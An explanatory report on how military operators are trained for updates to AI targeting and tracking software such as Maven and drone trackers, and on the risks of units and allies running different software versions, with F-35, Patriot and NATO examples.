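The Patriot Project Office had the figures it needed to write a good warning, but the developers of a retrained model may know only that its accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. All 18 machine-learning practitioners interviewed for *Zeno* (2023) said they updated their models. Many of their evaluations were inconsistent and spread across different tools, which made it hard to find what had got worse. Teams that relied on another company's AI service also could not control when or how it changed. The Pentagon is in the same position with the commercial language models inside Maven.

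If each test image is labeled with the terrain, weather and type of vehicle, a program can count both versions' errors for every label, and the developer can put the worst changes in the notice. However, this can reveal only patterns that someone thought to label, and it can also produce false ones. With 200 labels and a statistical test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, about ten labels would seem to have got worse even if nothing had changed. A pilot warned about all ten would avoid good targets for no reason.

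*Delta-Audit* (2025) proposes comparing the old and new models' reasoning directly. An attribution method scores how much each input feature contributed to a model's answer. Subtracting the old model's scores from the new one's shows which features now count for more. The study tried this only on small models of older types, with three standard datasets. Even if it worked on drone video, a pilot who learned that the new detector gives more weight to wheels would not know which trucks it will miss, though a tester could use that information to decide what to check.

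When developers can't find a pattern, the honest course is to tell crews so and ask them to check everything for a while. An analyst with spare time could do this, but a planner who approves a strike every few seconds would need a slower pace or the old version of the software.

### Experiments with examples and warnings

Showing people an update's effects can work better than describing them if the examples are well chosen. Solomon and colleagues compared four ways of presenting updates to 280 people who were correcting the ball-collecting agent. One group read a text notice and received each new version automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One saw them on the board it had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the agents' scores differed most.

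The choice of board mattered most when the update had made the agent worse overall. People who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, while those who saw the familiar board did so 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. The familiar board was better for judging how the agent had improved on that same board (89.8% against 77.7%). Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so asking crews whether they liked a briefing would be a poor way to evaluate it.

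The experiment is weaker evidence about text notices because the text group could not reject a bad update. That group's final agents scored 8.11 on average, against 9.77 for the group that saw the largest differences.

A drone maker could use the same method by collecting clips where the two trackers disagree and a person has marked the right answer. Forty 30-second clips take 20 minutes to watch. In combat, a pilot might need more than two weeks to see the outcomes of that many attacks.

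*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes a Tesla driver who tries each new release of the company's driver-assistance software on the same sections of road. If it does something really bad a few times, the driver stops using that release and waits for the next. Drone crews could do the same with little effort on a fixed practice course. But a release that behaves well on a familiar course may fail elsewhere, so crews would need to add scenes that the developer knows to be different.

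The software can also warn operators while they work, whenever it meets conditions it handles badly. In a driving experiment, *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, one group's instrument display showed the limits of the car's automation. These drivers understood the automation better in traffic jams and on bends, where the information stayed on screen for 8 and 20 seconds. They did no better on fog and missing lane markings, where it stayed for 3 seconds. The researchers suspected that drivers had no time to read it. The situations differed in other ways too, so this is weak evidence about how long a warning needs to be shown. Still, a pilot has little time to read during a drone's final approach, so pilots should learn most of what they have to know about a new version before take-off.

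### How aviation grades the training

Civil aviation has a system for deciding how much training a change requires. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) describes five levels of difference training, which covers only the differences between a new variant of an aircraft and one the pilot already flies.

| Grade | Minimum training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pilots read a bulletin or revised manual pages | New lights that pilots may choose to use |
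| B | Pilots get a lecture, video or computer lesson | A new audio system |
| C | Pilots practise on a device that reproduces the system | A new way of tuning the radios |
| D | Pilots practise on a device that can fly manoeuvres in real time | A speedbrake with variable positions |
| E | Pilots train in a full flight simulator, or in the aircraft | Differences large enough that pilots may need a separate licence endorsement |

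Grade A covers only changes that do no harm if the pilot never reads the bulletin or forgets it, and changes that are obvious and easy to accommodate. A retrained tracker with a few new errors would usually not qualify, because the pilot can't see from the screen that the tracker now jumps between trucks, and forgetting the warning could do harm. By aviation's standard, that update calls for at least grade B. Moving the cancel button would probably call for C or D, because people who know a new rule still press the old key when they are rushed.

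The manufacturer proposes the grade, but the FAA's board decides. The board chooses pilots to take the proposed training and tests whether they can fly the new variant. If they fail, the manufacturer can improve the training or accept a higher grade, but generally cannot move to a lower one. Each airline then designs its own course, which must meet or exceed the grade. The board also looks at changes that have accumulated over the aircraft's life. This is a sensible precaution after the 737 MAX, whose maker had a commercial interest in keeping training short.

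A board of this kind could not meet for every fortnightly drone release, but independent testers could run a smaller version of its test. They could give ten pilots only the notice, then show each of them 20 recorded scenes in which the old and new trackers behave differently. If the pilots trusted the new tracker where it failed, the update would need a higher grade. Observers at the CCW talks have asked for new training when autonomous weapons are modified, and a test like this would show how much training an update requires.

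### Training for Maven

U.S. Army trainers have had to concentrate on people who are new to Maven. The Army taught trainers from 23 to 27 February 2026 and planned an eight-hour hands-on course for operators. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said Maven was "being fielded so fast" that the Army had to deliver training as quickly as possible. The number of users doubled between January and September, so the newcomers alone would have kept the trainers busy.

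By June the Army had a six-hour basic course, a two-hour overview for senior leaders and a 40-hour course for soldiers who build applications. According to the Mission Command Center of Excellence's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026), the operator manual came with 70 tutorial videos and an AI assistant. Instructors travelled to Puerto Rico to train 12 soldiers whose unit was about to deploy. The unit's commander said accelerated training was essential because the unit had lacked immediate access to Maven.

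The operator course there focused on maps and layers of data. Neither account mentions lessons on which objects the vision models mislabel or how a new model differs from the last, though short news stories could easily omit this. A soldier's sense of which detections to doubt goes out of date after a model update, and a course on maps would not correct it.

The *Curriculum Maintenance SOP* (2026), a draft marked unofficial, sets out a more detailed plan. It appeared on a non-government website under the name of USAREUR-AF, the US Army's command for Europe and Africa, and may never have taken effect. One person would check Palantir's release notes every week, and staff would review training manuals within 30 days of a major release and within 60 days of a minor one. A change would be major if it altered the steps of a task or added a capability, and minor if it altered the wording of a procedure.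 A new vision model that leaves every step the same but misidentifies bulldozers as tanks fits neither category. The timetable would also be too slow for language models that arrive every few weeks.

The Army has people who could pass on better notices. According to the U.S. Army's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills*, instructors from across the service took a five-day course in May and were expected to teach soldiers at their home bases. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October and encouraged each to appoint someone to lead the rollout.

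### What Ukrainian schools do

Ukrainian training changes much faster. Drone schools there revise lessons as often as every two weeks, according to a Business Insider report by Sinead Baker reproduced in *Ukraine's Drone Schools Change Lessons Biweekly To Keep Up With War* (JL, 2025). Graduates at the front use group chats to tell their instructors what has changed, and they report new Russian developments to manufacturers.

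The schools mostly reach beginners. By spring 2026 the great majority of new pilots went to a flight school first, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*. An experienced pilot who gets a new tracker in the next crate can turn to the chats, where one crew's warning can reach hundreds of others in minutes. But the chats only cover what pilots happen to notice, so a rare fault may take weeks to appear. A mistaken theory about the tracker can spread as fast as a warning, and the users of the photo website came up with several mistaken theories of their own.

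Simulators might suit these pilots better. Euromaidan Press reports that a free Ukrainian simulator now includes accurate models of two interceptor drones, the P1-SUN and the Bullet, so that crews can practise on the drones they will fly. A simulator that copied a drone's flight but gave it a perfect tracker would teach pilots to trust the tracker too much. To help with updates, a simulator would have to reproduce the errors of the current tracker software, and its makers would need a new file with every release.

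### How many hours it would take

The yearly training load is the number of releases multiplied by the minutes of training for each and the number of operators. In the estimates below, only the numbers of Maven users and the six-hour course length come from published accounts. The estimates assume monthly releases for Maven, fortnightly releases for drones, and 200 pilots in a brigade.

| Training for each release | Operators | Releases a year | Hours per operator a year | Total hours a year |
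|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-minute notice, Marine users of Maven | 5,500 | 12 | 2 | 11,000 |
| Six-hour course again, Marine users | 5,500 | 12 | 72 | 396,000 |
| 10-minute notice, all Maven users | 100,000 | 12 | 2 | 200,000 |
| 30-minute lesson with examples, all Maven users | 100,000 | 12 | 6 | 600,000 |
| 30-minute lesson with examples, drone brigade | 200 | 26 | 13 | 2,600 |
| Two hours in a simulator, drone brigade | 200 | 26 | 52 | 10,400 |

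At 1,800 working hours a year, 600,000 hours is the work of about 330 people. That is a lot of time for one program, but it comes to only half an hour a month for each user. Repeating the basic course after every release would take each Marine nine working days a year and would mostly teach things that had not changed. For the drone pilots, 52 hours is more than a working week, and a brigade short of crews might refuse to give up that much time.

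Grading the updates would sharply cut the time pilots spend on them. If 22 of the 26 drone releases needed only a five-minute notice and the other four needed two hours each in a simulator, each pilot would spend about ten hours a year instead of 52. The saving depends on correct grading, and a drone maker in a hurry will be tempted to call every update grade A.

Preparing the lessons would take little time by comparison. If a developer needed 15 minutes to find, label and caption each of 40 clips, one release would take ten hours, and a year of fortnightly releases would take 260 hours. Every brigade that flew the drone could use the same clips. The developer's knowledge is a harder limit, because pilots can't learn from clips about an error that nobody has found.

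## Different software versions across units and allies

A force that updates its software often will usually have several versions in use, and a lesson about one version's faults helps only the crews who have that version. Suppose a drone maker releases new software every two weeks and a remote brigade takes eight weeks to use up a shipment of drones. By the time the brigade opens its last crate, up to five versions may be flying along the front.

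### Why fleets end up mixed

Some differences in software version are deliberate and brief, as when developers try a release on a few units first. Lost links also cause them, since a unit behind heavy jamming can't download an update and an underwater vehicle on a long patrol keeps the software it left port with. Weapons that learned in use would come to differ from one another even without a new release.

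Old hardware causes longer-lasting differences. A new model may need a faster chip than the one in last year's drones, so the developer has to maintain two versions of the software or stop updating the older drones.

Allies have further reasons to run different versions. The seller's government may remove sensitive functions from the export version or take months to license an update. Some countries pay for more support than others. Each country may also run its own tests and legal review before it accepts a new version, so one ally could field an update six months after another, or reject it on legal grounds.

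### Moving between versions and planning for several

The imaginary pilot, who now has the tracker that holds its lock through trees, may transfer to a brigade that still flies the old one. The pilot locks on at a tree line out of habit, and the drone loses the truck. A pilot who moves from the old tracker to the new one misses some chances by waiting for open ground, but waiting also protects them from the new tracker's fault of jumping between trucks. Moving back to an older version can therefore be more dangerous than moving to a newer one, even though the older version is familiar.

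A drone pilot may see no difference between two crates of drones running different software versions, whereas an airline pilot can tell which variant of an aircraft they are boarding. Printing the version number on each drone would cost almost nothing, but it would help only pilots who knew how the versions differed.

A commander who assumes that every unit's software works alike can send too many drones to some targets and too few to others. Suppose drones with the new version hit 70% of the time and drones with the old one hit 40%. A commander who knows only the average, 55%, sends three drones at each truck and expects at least one hit on 91% of the trucks (1 − 0.45³). The unit with the new version hits 97% of its trucks, but the unit with the old one hits 78%. To pass 90%, the unit with the old version needs five drones per truck, while the unit with the new one needs two.

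### Two batteries and one shared picture

Systems that exchange data can also interpret the data differently. For example, two air-defence batteries, North and South, might send reports to the same map. Software in each battery scores every radar track from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles an attack drone. North runs version 7, which labels a track "confirmed" at 0.6 or more. South runs version 8, which has a threshold of 0.8 because testers wanted fewer false alarms.

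Both batteries track the same object and give it a score of 0.7. North reports it as confirmed and South reports it as doubtful. If the map shows the latest report, the object's label changes from confirmed to doubtful when South's message arrives, and back again when North's next message arrives. A commander who may fire only at confirmed objects therefore has permission to fire at one moment and loses it a few seconds later, although the object has not changed.

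| Rule for the shared map | What the map shows | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The latest report wins | Confirmed and doubtful by turns | The decision depends on message timing |
| Any "confirmed" report wins | Confirmed | Every battery in effect works at 0.6, so South's stricter threshold achieves nothing |
| Any "doubtful" report wins | Doubtful | Drones that North alone would have engaged may get through |
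| Both reports appear, with version numbers | Confirmed by North, doubtful by South | The commander sees the disagreement but needs time to resolve it |

The last rule is the best when there are minutes to spare, but air defenders may have only seconds.

Sending scores instead of labels would settle this case, because both batteries would report 0.7. But a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing from two different neural networks. Suppose that in tests, 60% of the objects that version 7 scored at about 0.7 were attack drones, compared with 90% for version 8. South's "doubtful" would then be stronger evidence of an attack than North's "confirmed". Engineers can correct for this through calibration, which means testing both versions on the same recordings and replacing each score with the share of objects at that score that really were attack drones. The correction goes out of date when the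 enemy changes its drones, possibly faster for one version than the other.

### The F-35 and its two lines of software

The F-35, an American stealth fighter that allies also fly, is the best-documented case of an upgrade leaving a fleet with different software versions. Most of its software follows rules that engineers wrote, so the case shows how a fleet ends up with mixed versions but not how learned models behave in such a fleet.

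The upgrade, Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), gives the aircraft new main computers, more memory and new cockpit displays. Its software was due in the summer of 2023 but was unstable, and the military accepted no jets with the new hardware for a year from July 2023. The programme then resumed deliveries with a cut-down version of the software. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, developers made it by disabling some combat functions that jets with the older hardware, TR-2, already had. By the end of September 2025 the US services had 812 F-35s, including 158 in the new configuration, none of which was ready for combat.

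GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) counted 174 such jets by May 2025, presumably including allied aircraft, and reported that the programme was holding back about $5 million of the payment for each. In June 2026 the newer jets still could not fly in combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. For two years, commanders could not assume that the newest aircraft were the most capable.

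The older jets also had software problems. Their last planned software version needed at least 13 rounds of development instead of three, and it had still not been released to the field more than 45 months after its first test flight. Testers filed 17 fault reports on it during fiscal year 2025, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate regression testing. So engineers had to repair two lines of software at once, with too few test aircraft for either.

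The F-35 fleet will remain split between versions for years. A US officer quoted in Defence Industry Europe's *First operational F-35B Lightning II aircraft begin TR-3 upgrade work* said more than 700 jets already in service still need the TR-3 hardware.

### What the delay did to partner nations

Small air forces felt the delay more than the United States did because they have fewer jets to rearrange. *Denmark to bring home F-35 jets from Arizona amid upgrade delays* (Defense News, 2024) reported that Denmark had decided in June 2024 to bring home six older F-35s it was using to train pilots in Arizona. They would join four others in Denmark, and new jets with the cut-down software would replace them in Arizona. *Denmark flies home more F-35s for patrols to buffer upgrade delays* (Defense News, 2025) reported that by January 2025 six new jets had gone to the training base.

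Using these aircraft for training made sense because they could not be used for anything else, but Danish students could then learn on jets with the new cockpit displays and go home to fly jets with the old ones. Instructors can prepare them for the change because engineers know exactly how the two cockpits differ, but nobody could list every difference in how two versions of a neural network behave.

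The Netherlands had expected trouble and asked in late 2022 for six jets in the older configuration. Norwegian officials feared that they would receive several half-finished versions they could not manage, and one told Defense News, "We don't want interim configurations." Britain was due to receive 13 jets with the new hardware by the end of 2025 but did not expect a shortfall, according to Defense News' *F-35 delivery delays frustrate European air force upgrade plans* (2024).

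These differences matter in a joint operation because allies own more than 65% of the F-35s based in Europe and the Pacific, according to *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello* (2026). Masiello, who runs the F-35 programme, also told a Senate subcommittee that it was moving to software releases on fixed dates. Fixed dates should help 20 countries plan their changeovers, though a function that misses the date will have to wait for the next release.

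Even F-35s with identical software can carry different national data. Each jet uses mission data files, which describe the threats it may meet in an area and how to counter them. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC* lists 11 countries that pay for American help with developing and testing their own files. Italy has completed one itself. "Every nation approaches things somewhat differently," the director of the support centre said in Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*. Two allied jets could therefore give their pilots different information about the same radar signal. Israel even has the right to install its own software.

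### Patriot batteries then and now

The Patriot fault behind the failure to intercept the missile at Dhahran in 1991 was also a problem of mixed versions. While the correction was being distributed, a battery that had it could have run for days, but an identical one with the old software needed regular restarts. A commander looking at both on a map would have had no reason to treat them differently.

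More than a dozen countries now use Patriot, and their batteries differ in design as well as age. Some fire older interceptors that explode near the target, while others fire newer ones that hit it directly, and the software has to handle whichever type the battery has. Poland, which signed its contract in 2018, controls its batteries through IBCS, a newer American command system that most other users lack. Ukraine's batteries came from several donors, and Germany and the United States sent the first in 2023. Armies rarely publish which software build a battery runs, so outsiders can't tell whether two countries' batteries would classify the same object the same way.

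### Autonomy software that the Air Force can swap

The US Air Force is deliberately making it easier to run different companies' software on its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. It owns a common design, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, that defines how the software that flies the mission connects to the aircraft. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had put software from Collins on General Atomics' YFQ-42 and software from Shield AI on Anduril's YFQ-44, as Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026) reported. The YFQ-42 flew for more than four hours with the Collins package, according to Army Recognition's *General Atomics YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft completes first semi-autonomous mission* (2026).

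According to Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests*, Anduril announced on 26 February that one YFQ-44A had used both Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's own Lattice software in a single flight. The aircraft completed tests with one package and then switched to the other before landing.

The swap proves that both packages fit the same aircraft, not that they fly alike. The Air Force has little reason to want them to, because it is looking for the better one. But a fighter pilot who tells an uncrewed jet to attack a radar needs to know whether it will turn back or go around if it meets an unexpected missile battery. If that depends on the package, the pilot has to know which one is on board, and a switch in mid-flight would change the jet's behavior while it looked the same.

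The mixture may be temporary. The Air Force plans to buy at least 150 of these aircraft from two makers by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Three companies are competing to supply the software, and the Air Force expects to make its final choice by the summer of 2027, Defense One (2026) reported in June. Even with a single supplier, the common design would make the software easier to replace later.

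### NATO's own Maven

NATO bought its own version of Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). Janes reported that NATO installed the software one headquarters at a time, starting with its main operational headquarters in Belgium and the one at Brunssum in the Netherlands. The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and has more than 10,000 users.

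Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs the project, said in SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that NATO controls all revisions and updates. This lets NATO keep its own headquarters on the same version, but a different authority decides when the American Maven changes, so the two systems are likely to diverge.

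NATO's and the Pentagon's versions of the Maven Smart System already support different language models. NATO's version can run any model, such as those from France's Mistral and America's Meta, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. The Pentagon's version uses models from other companies. An American officer posted to a NATO headquarters would have to learn again which summaries to check, but may not realise this, because the product has the same name and probably a similar screen.

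### What common standards settle

Allies were working on exchanging data long before they used AI. Federated Mission Networking, NATO's effort to connect national networks, grew out of the difficulty of linking allied forces in Afghanistan. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who leads AI work on NATO's Maven, told SIGNAL Media that after a decade the effort was still making "incremental, really hard progress". Its members agree to meet sets of specifications called baselines. Forces therefore become compatible at the pace of the slowest member, which is a poor fit for software that changes every two weeks.

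NATO also has standards for labelling data. NATO's Maven complies with two of them, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026). STANAG 4774 defines how to write a security label, and STANAG 4778 defines how to attach it to a piece of data. Such labels can enforce national limits on use. If a country shares a satellite image but marks it "not for targeting", Lubecke explained, the software keeps the image out of the targeting screens, so a user can't pick it by mistake. This is much more reliable than a note in an email, and it works whichever AI model examines the image.

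As a side effect of the labels, however, two analysts from different countries may see different images of the same village and reach different conclusions even if their software is identical.

A standard can define the word "confirmed", the report format and the units of distance, but it cannot make two neural networks give the same answer, because each developer trained its network's weights on its own data. Networks that meet the same accuracy requirement can still disagree. Two detectors that each correctly classify 900 of 1,000 images as truck or not truck might agree on every image, or disagree on as many as 200 if they make their errors on different ones.

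The direct remedy is for allies to measure the disagreement by running their versions on the same recordings and comparing the answers. Each country could run its own version privately and share only the answers, so nobody would have to hand over a model. Allies could also compare versions during large exercises, which the F-35's testers already use to check how new software works with other aircraft. But the number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from ten with five versions to 15 with six, so testers would probably have to limit themselves to the versions that units are most likely to use together. Attaching the version number to every report would at least let a receiving headquarters look up what testers had found.

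### When variety protects

A force that runs one software version everywhere is easier to train and command, but a single flaw can make all of it fail. Suppose a new camouflage pattern has a 20% chance of fooling any given detector. If every drone runs the same detector, there is a 20% chance that the whole force fails at once. If half the drones run a second detector with unrelated weaknesses, that chance falls to 4% (0.2 × 0.2), and there is a 32% chance that half the force fails. The average number of drones that fail is the same in both cases, but total failure is less likely with two detectors.

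The F-35 shows an unplanned benefit of running different software versions. When the new software failed, about 80% of the American fleet was unaffected, according to The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026). F-35s fought in the 2026 war with Iran while the newest jets were confined to training. If the programme had moved every jet to the new configuration at once, few might have been available for combat.

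Two different detectors can also check each other. If each finds 90% of military trucks and mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for them, and their errors are unrelated, requiring both to agree cuts the mistakes to 0.25% while still finding 81% of the trucks. Running two copies of the same version on the same image adds nothing, because both make the same mistakes. A headquarters that receives two "confirmed" reports should therefore find out whether they came from different software.

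These figures assume that the models' weaknesses are unrelated, which is doubtful. Many Ukrainian companies train on the same Avengers footage, so their models probably miss the same kinds of camouflage. Having two suppliers is weak evidence that the models have different weaknesses. Testers can measure the overlap by counting how often both models fail on the same images.

Variety may also help an enemy who can choose where to attack. In the camouflage example, there is a 36% chance that the pattern fools at least one of the two detectors, compared with 20% when there is only one. If the enemy learns which brigade flies the vulnerable version, it can send its painted trucks through that brigade's sector. Variety therefore protects best when different versions cover the same ground, so that one unit's drones can find what another's miss, and much less when each version is used on its own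 stretch of the front, as happens if brigades buy their drones separately.
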